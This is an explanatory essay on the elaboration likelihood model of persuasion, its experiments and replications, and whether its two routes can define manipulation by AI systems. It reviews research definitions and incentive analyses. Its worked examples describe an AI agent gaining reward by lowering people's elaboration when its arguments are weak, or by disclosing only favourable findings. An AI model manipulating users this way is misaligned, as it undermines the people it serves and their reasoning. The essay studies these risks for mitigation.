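# The elaboration likelihood model of persuasion and the line between AI manipulation and argument

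## The two routes to persuasion and how well the model has held up

The elaboration likelihood model is a theory in social psychology about how messages change people's attitudes. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed it from the late 1970s and set it out in full in 1986. They hold that persuasion takes two main routes. Sometimes people think through the arguments for a position, and sometimes they rely on something simpler, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. Writers on artificial intelligence often draw a similar line when they try to distinguish AI systems that argue with people from those that manipulate them. Some cite Petty and Cacioppo, and many share the idea without citing the model. Whether this line can separate argument from manipulation depends partly on what the psychologists claimed and how well their claims have held up in the laboratory.

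### The puzzle about expert speakers

By the 1970s researchers had run many experiments on persuasion but had found few rules that held across them. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) pointed out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that even expertise made a person more persuasive in only some experiments. In others it had no effect, and in a few it made the person less persuasive. Nearly every other variable studied had a similarly mixed record.

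They proposed that the experiments had mixed two processes. A speaker's expertise should matter a good deal to listeners who are not weighing the arguments and much less to listeners who are, so experiments that differed in how hard people were thinking would produce different results.

In the elaboration likelihood model, an attitude is someone's general evaluation of a person, object or issue, favourable or unfavourable. Elaboration is the extent to which someone thinks carefully about information relevant to the issue. Attitude change takes the central route when it comes mostly from thinking about the arguments, and the peripheral route when it comes mostly from peripheral cues. These cues are features of the situation, such as a likeable source or the number of arguments, that can shift an attitude without any scrutiny of the arguments.

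Petty and Cacioppo compare the two routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and checks each option against what she remembers of the subject. The other does not know the material and picks answers by rules of thumb, such as "a" seldom being right. The second student may be thinking quite hard, but about test-taking in general rather than the question. Similarly, a listener may infer that a speaker must be honest because he is arguing against his own interest. Petty and Cacioppo still put this listener on the peripheral route, because he never evaluated the arguments. They also do not claim that the well-prepared student will reason logically or get the answer right.

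### The seven postulates

The theory has seven postulates and starts from the assumption that people want to hold correct attitudes. Petty and Cacioppo add that no attitude is correct in an absolute sense. People judge correctness by their own standards, often by whether others agree. Petty and Cacioppo suspect that people ultimately consider an attitude "correct" if they see it as good for their well-being. The assumption therefore describes what people want and doesn't imply that careful thought leads them to the truth.

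The effort people will make to reach a correct attitude varies by person and by occasion. When the Treasury Secretary proposes a tax change, one voter goes to the library and recalculates his own taxes under the new rules, while another simply trusts the Secretary. The amount of elaboration depends on motivation and ability. Motivation is higher when the issue affects the person directly, and in people with a strong "need for cognition", a lasting tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. Ability depends on factors such as prior knowledge, how clear the message is and whether anything is distracting the listener. Elaboration needs both, so a motivated listener who cannot follow the message has to fall back on cues.

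Under the third postulate, a variable can affect attitudes by serving as an argument, by serving as a cue, or by changing how much or in what direction people think. The next two postulates concern the last of these. Some variables make people scrutinise a message more or less, in a fairly even-handed way, so that good arguments look better and bad ones worse as scrutiny rises. Others bias people's thinking by making favourable or unfavourable thoughts come more easily. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a couple choosing a mortgage, who want the best loan and do not care which bank offers it. Parents deciding whether their children are delinquents may think just as hard, but one of the answers threatens them. People can therefore think a great deal about a message and still be very biased, though the psychologists doubt that purely objective or purely biased thinking is common. Recent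 work suggests that the bias can be large. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports three experiments in which people's prior beliefs about a political topic affected their evaluation of arguments more than the arguments' actual quality did.

The sixth postulate is that cues matter less the more closely people scrutinise the arguments. Elaboration is therefore a continuum, from no thought about the message to full consideration of every argument. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, describes the two routes as convenient, idealised extremes, with mixtures of both in between. He also notes that a rival theory, Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, drops the trade-off and allows the two processes to add together.

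Finally, according to the model, attitudes formed by the central route should last longer, predict behaviour better and resist counter-persuasion more than attitudes based on cues. Petty and Cacioppo originally set out to explain why some attitude changes last and others fade. They argue that someone who evaluates each argument repeatedly recalls what they already believe about the subject and connects the new material to it, whereas a cue may require them to do this only once. They limit the claim to people whose attitudes changed by the same amount after the same message. A cue can also produce a lasting attitude if it is repeated enough, which is one reason advertisers and political campaigns keep repeating themselves.

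### The razor experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, gave 160 undergraduates at the University of Missouri a booklet of twelve magazine advertisements. One was for a fictitious product, Edge disposable razors. The researchers varied three things about it and randomly assigned 20 students to each of the eight combinations.

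The first factor was involvement. Half the students learned that they would choose a disposable razor as a thank-you gift, and that Edge razors would soon be on sale in their city. The other half learned that they would choose a toothpaste, and that the makers were testing Edge only on the East Coast. The second factor was the strength of the five arguments for the razor. In the strong version, the razor had given twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor, and a special coating prevented nicks and rust. In the weak version, it floated in water and "can only be used once but will be memorable". The third factor was the endorsers, who were either two well-known athletes or two unfamiliar middle-aged people from Bakersfield, California.

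Students then rated the razor on scales from −4 to +4. The averages were as follows.

| Involvement | Endorser | Weak arguments | Strong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Ordinary citizens | −0.12 | 0.96 |
| Low | Celebrities | 1.21 | 1.85 |
| High | Ordinary citizens | −1.10 | 1.98 |
| High | Celebrities | −1.36 | 1.80 |

Celebrity endorsers raised the rating by about 1.1 points among students with little at stake but made no reliable difference among those about to choose a razor. Ratings were about 0.9 points higher with strong arguments than with weak ones at low involvement, and about 3.1 points higher at high involvement. Both interactions with involvement were statistically significant (F = 5.94, p < 0.02 for the endorser; F = 18.47, p < 0.0001 for the arguments).

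Argument quality still mattered at low involvement, which fits a continuum better than a switch between two routes. The researchers also hoped to observe elaboration directly by asking students to list the thoughts they had had while reading the advertisement. But the students listed barely more than one thought each about the product, and the manipulations had no effect on the number. Petty and colleagues attributed this to the delay, since the question came after all twelve advertisements. They may well be right, but the study's evidence that involved students thought harder is still only the pattern of their ratings.

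The strong arguments raised students' stated willingness to buy the razor, but the celebrities did not. Attitudes correlated more closely with buying intentions at high involvement (0.59) than at low involvement (0.36), as the last postulate predicts, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.07). Intentions stated minutes later are also weak evidence of lasting change.

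An earlier experiment found the same pattern with a policy instead of a product. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), 145 students listened to strong or weak arguments for a compulsory final-year exam. The researchers told them the arguments came from either a Princeton professor's commission or a high-school class. Students responded mainly to the arguments when the exam was due to start the next year, and mainly to the source when it was ten years off.

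### What makes an argument "strong"

The method needs a set of strong arguments and a set of weak ones, which Petty and Cacioppo find by pretesting. They write a pool of arguments and ask a separate group of people to think about them. Those that draw mostly favourable thoughts go into the strong message, and those that draw mostly counterarguments go into the weak one. One strong argument for the exam cited a five-year study at Duke University in which grades rose 31% after the university introduced such exams, against 8% at comparable schools. A weak one mentioned a friend of the author's who had taken the exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

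O'Keefe objected in 1990 that this makes the theory's best-known finding true by definition. If strong arguments are defined as those that people like when they think about them, then finding that strong arguments persuade people who are thinking is, in O'Keefe's comparison, like finding that bachelors are unmarried. An experiment that failed to find the effect would not count against the theory, since its defenders could always say the manipulations had failed.

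The defence is that these experiments use argument quality to detect thought. As Petty and colleagues explain in the exam study, the quality of the arguments can only make a difference if listeners consider their merits, so a wide gap between the effects of strong and weak messages is a sign of elaboration. The pretest guarantees that the gap will appear among people who are thinking. But the predictions of interest are that the gap will widen when students hear that an exam starts next year, and that the effect of the speaker's expertise will shrink at the same time. The pretest guarantees neither result, so the reasoning seems to me free of circularity as far as it goes.

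The defence leaves open why the strong arguments work. Areni, in *The effects of structural and grammatical variables on persuasion*, complained that researchers had treated argument quality as "an expedient methodological tool" and had never explained why some arguments persuade better. Areni and Lutz had earlier separated two ingredients of argument quality in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (1988): how likely the proposal is to lead to some outcome, and how desirable that outcome is. They concluded that the standard materials confound the two.

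*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) reports that two judges assessed the eighteen exam arguments with a checklist from argumentation theory, which included questions such as whether a claimed effect might have another cause. The judges gave unfavourable answers to 3% of the questions for the strong arguments and 25% for the weak ones. So the arguments the pretest had picked out as strong were also better by an independent standard.

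In the second half of the study, sixty Dutch students read a case for an oral final exam. Half the copies had flaws planted in the reasoning but promised the same benefits. In one flawed argument, the university that reported higher grades had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. The flaws made no difference to attitudes, even among students who expected to sit the exam. With fifteen students in each group, that null result means little by itself, but only two of the 302 thoughts the students wrote down touched on the flaws. People who are thinking about a message can apparently respond to the appeal of its promises and miss the bad reasoning behind them. Argument quality in these experiments is a measure of the thoughts an argument produces, not of its soundness, and every strong argument for the Edge razor was invented.

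### One variable in several roles

Petty and Cacioppo define an argument as any information that bears on what a particular person thinks is central to the matter. They imagine a cigarette advertisement that shows riders in majestic mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. For a teenage smoker who cares mostly about image, the mountains are relevant information and can persuade by the central route. For a teenager who does not smoke, the twenty reasons may work as a cue because there are so many.

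The same feature can also change how much people think. Petty and colleagues cite an experiment in which rhetorical questions made listeners think more about a message of little personal importance but interfered with their thinking about an important one.

This flexibility invites the complaint that the model can fit any result, and one of its own early experiments shows why. In 1980 Petty and Cacioppo ran a forerunner of the razor experiment with a shampoo, and expected attractive endorsers to matter mainly when involvement was low. Attractiveness mattered equally at both levels of involvement. The explanation offered afterwards was that the endorsers' hair had served as visual evidence that the shampoo worked, so for involved students their looks were an argument.

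Defenders of the model reply to this complaint that the amount of elaboration predicts which role a variable plays. Petty's slides for the National Cancer Institute (2020) give emotion as an example. At the high-thinking end of the continuum, people examine a feeling as evidence and ask whether someone making them happy is a good reason to like that person. At the low end, the feeling can affect their attitude without being examined. This restricts what the model allows, but only if researchers establish beforehand how much people are thinking and whether the feature is relevant to the merits. The razor experiment met the second condition because the researchers had checked in advance that most people thought celebrity irrelevant to a razor's quality, but the shampoo experiment did not meet it.

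### The replication record

Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis pooled experiments on the model's core prediction, that argument quality matters more when people process a message centrally. On average, the results supported the prediction. However, that average depends on the quality of the studies, and many in this literature were small.

A larger test concerned need for cognition. In 1983 Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris reported that students high in this trait were more sensitive to the strength of arguments for a comprehensive exam, a result that is now textbook material, as in Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) included it among ten known effects rerun in 20 university participant pools. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of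 replications, the 2,365 students found the strong arguments more compelling than the weak ones, a difference that accounted for about 3% of the variance, but the interaction with need for cognition was not reliably different from zero. This also bears on O'Keefe's charge, because the prediction failed even though the arguments worked as expected from the pretest.

Petty and Cacioppo responded in 2016 that the replicators' choices of method had predictable consequences, the kind of response O'Keefe had foreseen. But Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu then tested this explanation. In 2017 they ran a revised procedure alongside the one from Many Labs 3, and found the original effect only with the revised procedure.

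Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, repeated that comparison in nine places with 1,219 people. The interaction appeared with the revised procedure (p < 0.001), but it was much smaller than Luttrell and his co-authors had reported. Its estimated f² was 0.025, meaning it explained about a fortieth as much variation in attitudes as the analysis left unexplained. The researchers could not confirm that the revised procedure did better than the old one (p = 0.135). So the effect is probably real and small, and the explanation for the earlier failure remains unproven. A study needs a little over 300 people, about twice as many as saw the razor advertisement, to detect an interaction of that size four times out of five. Involvement may have a stronger effect than a personality trait, so the razor result need not be a fluke, but its effect sizes are somewhat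 doubtful.

Defenders of the model can still question what a failed replication means. Wegener and Fabrigar (2018), in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, argue that replicators should have to rule out rival explanations, including the possibility that the old materials no longer measure the same thing in a new sample. This standard is fair in general, but it gives less reason to doubt the arguments used in Many Labs 3, because students there still found the strong ones stronger than the weak ones.

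*Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model* challenges the trade-off more directly, testing it against the Bayesian view that people combine the quality of an argument and the reliability of its source into one overall judgement of strength. Participants read about a fictitious character and judged how strongly that character would believe a claim. Both factors affected their judgements whether or not the character was thinking hard, and the Bayesian predictions fitted better. The result is more consistent with the "unimodel" of Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), which treats cues and arguments as the same kind of evidence. But participants were judging someone else's belief, and may have weighed both factors carefully themselves even when the character was supposed to be thinking very little. The experiment tests how people expect persuasion to work more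 directly than whether a message changes their own attitudes.

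## The case for defining manipulation as influence that avoids argument

The distinction between the two routes to persuasion resembles one that moral philosophers drew for separate reasons. Many of them hold that influence is manipulative when it bypasses a person's rational deliberation. This bypassing account of manipulation is appealing because people value autonomy, the ability to live by one's own choices.

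### Why getting round someone's reasoning seems wrong

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that coercion takes away a person's options, while manipulation leaves them alone and perverts how the person decides among them. For Raz, autonomous people shape their lives through their own choices, so manipulation can damage autonomy as much as coercion can.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds that influence is manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage people's capacity for reflection. Such influence treats people as things to steer and gives them too little chance to judge for themselves.

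Technology ethicists Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not consciously aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). Jones and Bergen (2024) explain the link to autonomy in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models. People who change their minds through open argument understand how and why they did so, and can endorse the new belief as their own. People who discover they were manipulated feel "played", and may be unable to understand their own motives.

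The bypassing account is more plausible if it says that manipulation gets past conscious scrutiny, rather than past reasoning altogether. The clearest cases of influence that bypasses all reasoning are imaginary, such as a subliminal "Drink Coke" message that makes people buy a drink without any thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real subliminal advertising almost certainly has no such power, and ordinary manipulators who charm people or make them feel guilty do not switch off their targets' reasoning completely. Influence can escape scrutiny because the target doesn't notice it, but the philosopher Radim Belohrad argues that a hidden intention may be enough, since people who misread what someone wants from them may see no reason to be on guard. For instance, a customer may know that a shop's chatbot is recommending a product but not that the shop set it up to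 push whatever has the highest margin.

One objection is that some non-rational influence is unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation as having either a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and patients are more likely to agree to the operation when they hear the first. If both descriptions sway patients, it seems harsh to call the surgeon manipulative for picking one. The encyclopedia's reply is an analogy in which Jones cannot avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway car, but is still not entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, speakers cannot help having a voice and a reputation, but they can still misuse them.

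### What the peripheral route adds

Philosophers who use the metaphor of "bypassing" have not agreed on what mental process it describes. The peripheral route looks like a good candidate, and Petty and Cacioppo's experiments offer a way to detect it.

Researchers can measure bypassing by swapping strong arguments for weak ones, as in the razor experiment, and seeing how much difference it makes. Because they compare groups, they cannot tell whether a particular person ignored the arguments.

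The model also makes bypassing a matter of degree, which fits Sunstein's definition, where influence can be more or less manipulative. According to the model, attitudes formed by the central route last longer and are more resistant to attack. This fits the idea that people can stand by what they have thought through.

The model's most useful contribution is to explain what a manipulator stands to gain. Peripheral cues matter more as people think less, so a speaker with a poor case and an attractive manner has a reason to keep the audience from thinking, perhaps by hurrying them or making the subject seem unimportant. This suggests a stronger version of the bypassing account, in which the manipulator lowers people's elaboration, or exploits elaboration that is already low, to get a result that the arguments would not have produced. A scientist who wears a good suit to present sound evidence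 to an attentive audience is not manipulating anyone in this version, although the suit is a peripheral cue.

### Definitions for AI systems

Researchers at Google DeepMind (formerly DeepMind) and their co-authors have written three definitions of manipulation that build bypassing in. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, were concerned with language agents, machine learning systems that act only by producing text. They call an agent's communication manipulative if a human registers something from the agent and then responds in a way that benefits the agent, as a result of any one of three causes:

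- the communication has bypassed the human's rational deliberation;
- the human has adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an inappropriate emotion;
- the human is under pressure, because the agent will impose a cost for not doing what it says.

Only the first cause belongs to the bypassing account. The other two come from rival theories that treat manipulation as trickery or as pressure. Kenton and colleagues added them partly because they found it unclear what counts as bypassing.

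The benefit condition is unusual because it is often hard to say what a human manipulator gains. For an AI system, developers can check the training objective to see whether the human's response would give the system a higher reward or a lower loss. The condition separates manipulation that the objective encourages from random mistakes, and developers can hope to remove the first kind by changing the objective. The definition does not require the agent to intend to manipulate, so researchers do not have to decide whether a language model has intentions.

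The definition is very broad, as Kenton and colleagues admit. It can cover graphic pictures of the damage done by smoking, and even a joke that relies on the listener briefly believing something false. They would rather know about all such behaviour, including behaviour that benefits people, and they take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong. This approach is sensible for a monitoring tool, but it means that meeting the definition does not show that a system has done anything objectionable.

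*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines both rational persuasion and manipulation in terms of outputs that are likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their behaviours, beliefs or preferences. Rationally persuasive outputs do this by giving "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". Manipulative outputs do it by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or by misrepresenting information. Manipulative outputs must also be likely to "subvert or degrade" the autonomy, quality or integrity of the user's decision-making.

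Patients who follow a doctor's advice because doctors usually know best are using a heuristic, and without the last clause, the definition might class the doctor as manipulative. The definition also drops the benefit condition, and the word "likely" means that evaluators can apply it to a text before the text has convinced anybody.

El-Sayed and colleagues add that an argument in a language or technical vocabulary the listener cannot understand is manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. The elaboration likelihood model helps explain why. Listeners who cannot follow an argument have little but cues to judge it by, and the jargon may itself work as a cue to expertise. Rational persuasion therefore has to offer reasons that the listener can examine.

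The same paper makes a practical case for judging the process of persuasion as well as its outcome. An AI system that persuades people to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. Developers cannot always foresee the outcome, but they can check whether the system is using fear or false claims to persuade. Manipulation also makes bad outcomes more likely, because it leaves people less able to make a well-informed choice. The authors concede that the line between the two kinds of influence is "hard to sustain in practice". For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client in the same conversation.

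Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) build on this work in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, defining harmful manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason", whether by exploiting heuristics and biases or by misrepresenting information. In rational persuasion, people change their minds only if the evidence holds up when they examine it. The word "deliberately" seems to restore the intent requirement that Kenton and colleagues dropped. In their experiments, however, Akbulut and colleagues count instances of eight manipulative cues in a model's responses, including appeals to guilt and false urgency, without trying to establish what the model intends.

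They use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably because they hold that bypassing someone's reasoning is itself a harm, even if nothing bad follows. By contrast, they say, the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when these cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

The three definitions come largely from one group of researchers refining its own idea, so their similarity is weaker support for the bypassing account than it looks. Zachary Kenton and Tom Everitt worked on both the 2021 and 2024 papers, and Laura Weidinger worked on the 2021 paper and, with Seliem El-Sayed, the 2026 one.

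### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, decline to pick a definition. They describe four axes along which definitions vary.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people in some way if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. It has *intent* if it makes sense to understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. *Harm* is the hardest to define. One proposal is that an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it, but applying this means deciding what would have happened otherwise, and people often change their minds without being manipulated.

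None of the four is a straightforward requirement. An incentive is not enough, because a system may never learn to act on it. It may not be necessary either, since an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance. A definition that doesn't require intent might cover behaviour that a system produces once by chance while exploring. Requiring harm makes the definition depend on contested values, but without that requirement, a definition could count all deliberate influence as manipulative, including that of software that chooses maths exercises to help students learn.

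The bypassing account relies mostly on covertness, which Carroll and colleagues think is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it and coerced if they do not. But it is hard to say what people must know, since someone might realise that an AI system is recommending videos without knowing how it chooses them or what its training rewarded.

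None of these four papers on AI cites Petty and Cacioppo. El-Sayed and colleagues come closest to the same literature. They draw on research on persuasion and cite Daniel O'Keefe, a critic of the elaboration likelihood model, for work on guilt. Their remarks on heuristics refer to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's studies of judgement and choice. The four papers' definitions resemble the model's two routes, but they are not based on the model or the experiments behind it.

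### Causal influence diagrams

Incentives are the axis with the most developed mathematics. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses them with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes represent what the agent is trying to maximise, and structure nodes represent the other relevant variables.

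Their main example of manipulation is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. The posts also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The system may therefore get more reward by making users more emotional, if emotional users are easier to predict.

To capture this, Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive. Call the agent's utility U and the variable of interest X. Suppose the agent makes its best decision, but X takes the value it would have had under some other decision, d. Write the resulting utility as U(X_d). The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, given what it can observe,

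E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

for every optimal policy, where E is the expected value. In other words, it matters to the agent what its decision does to X, apart from anything else the decision does. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision to the utility through X. "Allows" means that the incentive exists for some possible set of numbers. The graph alone cannot show how strong it is, or whether a given system will act on it.

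Designers can remove the incentive. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions doesn't increase the reward. The system might still change them as a side effect, which the definition is meant to exclude.

### A worked example

The same method can be applied to elaboration. The formula below is an illustration made for this text. It comes from none of the papers, and its numbers are arbitrary. Suppose an AI agent earns its reward by shifting a person's belief, and that

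belief shift = e × q + (1 − e) × k

where e is the person's elaboration, from 0 to 1, q is the effect the arguments would have if the person considered them fully, and k is the effect of a peripheral cue such as a confident tone. The formula builds in the model's claim that cues lose force as elaboration rises. Let k be 6. Strong arguments have q = 10, and weak ones, which put people off when they think about them, have q = −5.

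| Arguments | High elaboration (e = 0.8) | Low elaboration (e = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (q = 10) | 8 + 1.2 = 9.2 | 2 + 4.8 = 6.8 |
| Weak (q = −5) | −4 + 1.2 = −2.8 | −1 + 4.8 = 3.8 |

When the agent's arguments are strong, it does better if the person thinks carefully. When they are weak, careful thought turns the person against the agent's position, and the agent gains 6.6 points by reducing that thought. If its training is effective enough, an agent that can affect how much people think will learn to discourage thinking whenever its arguments are weak, even if nobody intends this.

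In general, each unit of elaboration changes the shift by q − k, so the agent gains from less thought whenever the cue is stronger than the arguments, even if the arguments are fairly good. If q is 4, the shift is 4.4 at high elaboration and 5.6 at low elaboration. This result depends on the trade-off between cues and arguments, which is absent from Shelly Chaiken's rival model. If the two effects add, so that the shift is e × q + k, reducing thought increases the shift only when the arguments are bad enough to backfire.

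In both rows of the table, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on elaboration, because its reward depends on how it affects e. With strong arguments, the incentive is to make people think more, as a good teacher does. Finding such an incentive therefore doesn't prove manipulation. An evaluator would also have to know whether the agent is trying to increase or decrease elaboration.

A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's effect that passes along one chosen path in the graph. If the agent switches from a message with weak arguments and high elaboration to one with strong arguments and low elaboration, the shift rises from −2.8 to 6.8, a total effect of 9.6. Changing only e, with the arguments still weak, raises the shift from −2.8 to 3.8, so the effect through elaboration is 6.6. Changing only q, with e still at 0.8, raises the shift from −2.8 to 9.2, so the effect through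 the arguments is 12. The two effects do not add up to 9.6 because better arguments help less when the person is hardly thinking about them.

This gives the bypassing account a precise form. Influence would be manipulative to the extent that it works through paths that avoid the person's evaluation of the arguments. It also suggests a remedy, rewarding the agent only for the path through the arguments. If the reward were calculated with e held at 0.8, the agent could no longer gain by distracting people and would gain 12 points by finding better arguments. But it could still invent arguments, and a convincing lie can score highly because q measures how people respond to an argument when they think about it. A rule against misrepresentation would therefore still be necessary.

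### Choosing the nodes for a real person

Carroll and colleagues describe a related proposal by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, in which designers define a "delicate state", the parts of a person, such as moods or beliefs, that the agent should have no incentive to change. Designers also specify how those parts would develop without the agent's interference. It is hard to decide which parts to include, because an agent that may not affect beliefs at all cannot inform anyone.

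The causal graph is also much harder to draw for a person than for software. Everitt and colleagues note that their method requires knowing the causal relationships, which often follow from how designers built the agent and its objective. A human listener has no designer who could supply them. Beliefs and preferences may not be distinct enough to be drawn as separate nodes, and Carroll and colleagues add that an AI system may represent people in terms that do not match human concepts at all. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that had applied causal influence diagrams to language models.

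Elaboration is no easier to determine, because experiments estimate it for groups and the agent's designers would need its value for one person in one conversation. The graph may also differ from person to person. A designer drawing it for Petty and Cacioppo's shampoo experiment would have put the endorsers' hair on the path for cues, but that was probably the wrong path for the involved students.

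## The case against using the two routes to define manipulation

Critics of the bypassing account point to manipulators who use only arguments and to honest speakers who persuade people who are relying on cues. Both kinds of counterexample also count against a definition based on the elaboration likelihood model, though the first is the more serious problem.

### Manipulating people with arguments

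Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a presidential candidate, Jones, who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture at rallies to win over religious conservatives. For this to work, the voters have to notice the quotations, infer that he is like them, and treat this as a reason to vote for him. If Jones is manipulating them, as he seems to be, he does it without bypassing their reasoning.

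This case is less of a problem for a definition based on the two routes. Voters who back Jones because he seems to share their faith have inferred something about the speaker and may never have weighed his policies. Petty and Cacioppo would probably put many of them on the peripheral route, along with the listener who trusts a man for arguing against his own interest. Defenders of the bypassing account can also weaken their claim slightly, as Gorin expects them to, and say that manipulation either bypasses or subverts people's reasoning.

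Gorin gives two more examples to rule out that fallback position. In one, somebody plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time. He spends those months earning your trust with sensible advice and sound arguments, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. In the other, a candidate called Green cares only about global warming but knows she cannot win on it. She adopts whatever other policies are most popular, argues for them well, and after the election pushes through emissions cuts that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones, so the voters had good reasons for their choice and acted on them. Green still seems to have manipulated them. The philosopher Claudia Mills had observed that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is a good one, and Gorin adds that good reasons sometimes work best.

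The false friend is a weak example of manipulation, since one could say that he only prepared to manipulate you. Green is a stronger example, but what seems wrong in her case is that she did not tell her voters that her only motive for running was a policy they opposed. This suggests that argument is most clearly manipulative when the speaker controls which facts the listener hears.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, examines a case in which Anna tries to persuade Bob of a strongly pro-choice view of abortion. She leaves out some facts about fetal development because Bob would count them against her view, and she thinks he would be wrong to do so.

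Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives it five conditions. The persuader is trying to convince a listener of a claim, and she sincerely believes it is true and justified. She knows of accurate information that the listener might take as important evidence against the claim, and she withholds it because she fears it will mislead him. Finally, the listener has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold it.

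The last condition excludes many cases. Jurors know that courts keep some evidence from them, and customers know that salespeople do not volunteer reasons to buy a rival product. Breakey also does not object to speakers who lead with their best points or run out of time. The difficult cases are those with mixed expectations, such as buying a car from a close friend who sells cars for a living.

Breakey considers rational manipulation more worrying than jingles or attractive models in advertisements. Thinking again can help people resist a jingle, but someone who thinks again after being rationally manipulated is still considering the facts that the manipulator chose.

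### Ten findings, four of them disclosed

An example shows how far selective disclosure can shift a belief. Suppose a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and ten independent findings bear on it. Four favour the claim, each doubling the odds that it is true, and six count against it, each halving those odds.

Someone who sees all ten findings multiplies the odds by 2⁴ and divides them by 2⁶, which leaves odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 0.20. Someone who sees only the four favourable findings, and does not suspect selection, reaches odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Every finding this person saw was true, and they weighed each one correctly.

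A suspicious listener can do better, but how much better depends on what they know. If they know that there were ten findings and that the speaker would have reported every favourable one, they can work out that the other six were unfavourable, which takes them back to 0.20.

Suppose instead they think the speaker would have stopped at four, however many favourable findings there were. They then learn only that at least four of the ten were favourable. A finding is worth a factor of 2 if, for example, it had a two-thirds chance of being favourable if the claim is true and a one-third chance if it is false. The chance of at least four favourable findings out of ten is then 98% if the claim is true and 44% if it is false. The odds that the claim is true are therefore about 2.2 to 1, a probability of 0.69. A listener with no idea how many findings exist can only guess at the correction.

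The example fits Breakey's definition only loosely, because a speaker who weighed all ten findings in this way would think the claim probably false. To be in Anna's position, she would have to believe that the six unfavourable findings were misleading. But the example still shows why the route cannot define manipulation. The unsuspecting listener is on the central route throughout, and careful thought makes things worse, since a lazy listener who took in only two of the four findings would have stopped at 0.80. Rewarding an AI agent only for the effect of its arguments would not help either, because selecting the facts is a good way to increase that effect.

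Breakey argues that Bob's new belief is fragile because he may later learn the facts Anna withheld. But if attitudes formed by careful thought resist attack, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts, a belief Bob formed by thinking through a one-sided case could be harder to correct than one he took from a slogan.

### When a cue is a good reason

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that the bypassing criterion also classes innocent influence as manipulation. People often accept testimony once they judge the source credible, without consciously reasoning about the matter itself. They also rely on mental shortcuts, such as favouring the option they recognise, which is sensible when the better options tend to be better known. Klenk takes "bypassing" to mean avoiding conscious deliberation, and on that reading both count as bypassing. But a weather forecaster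 doesn't manipulate people who take an umbrella on her word. Her expertise is a peripheral cue, but it also makes her forecast good evidence of rain.

Nudges steer people by changing how a choice is presented, but some may also give them reasons. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, discusses the philosopher Neil Levy's argument that when employers automatically enrol new staff in a pension scheme, they implicitly recommend it. Enrolment isn't direct evidence that the pension is good for anyone's finances, but employees with grounds to trust the company respond rationally if they stay in. McKenna accepts this for pensions but doubts that it holds for every nudge. The image of a fly in a urinal, for example, reduces splashing without recommending anything.

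McKenna, who uses the elaboration likelihood model by name, also warns that a message's content does not show how people process it. People may accept a text full of arguments only because it agrees with their politics. Conversely, conservatives who hear climate change described as a business opportunity may give the scientific evidence a fair hearing for the first time.

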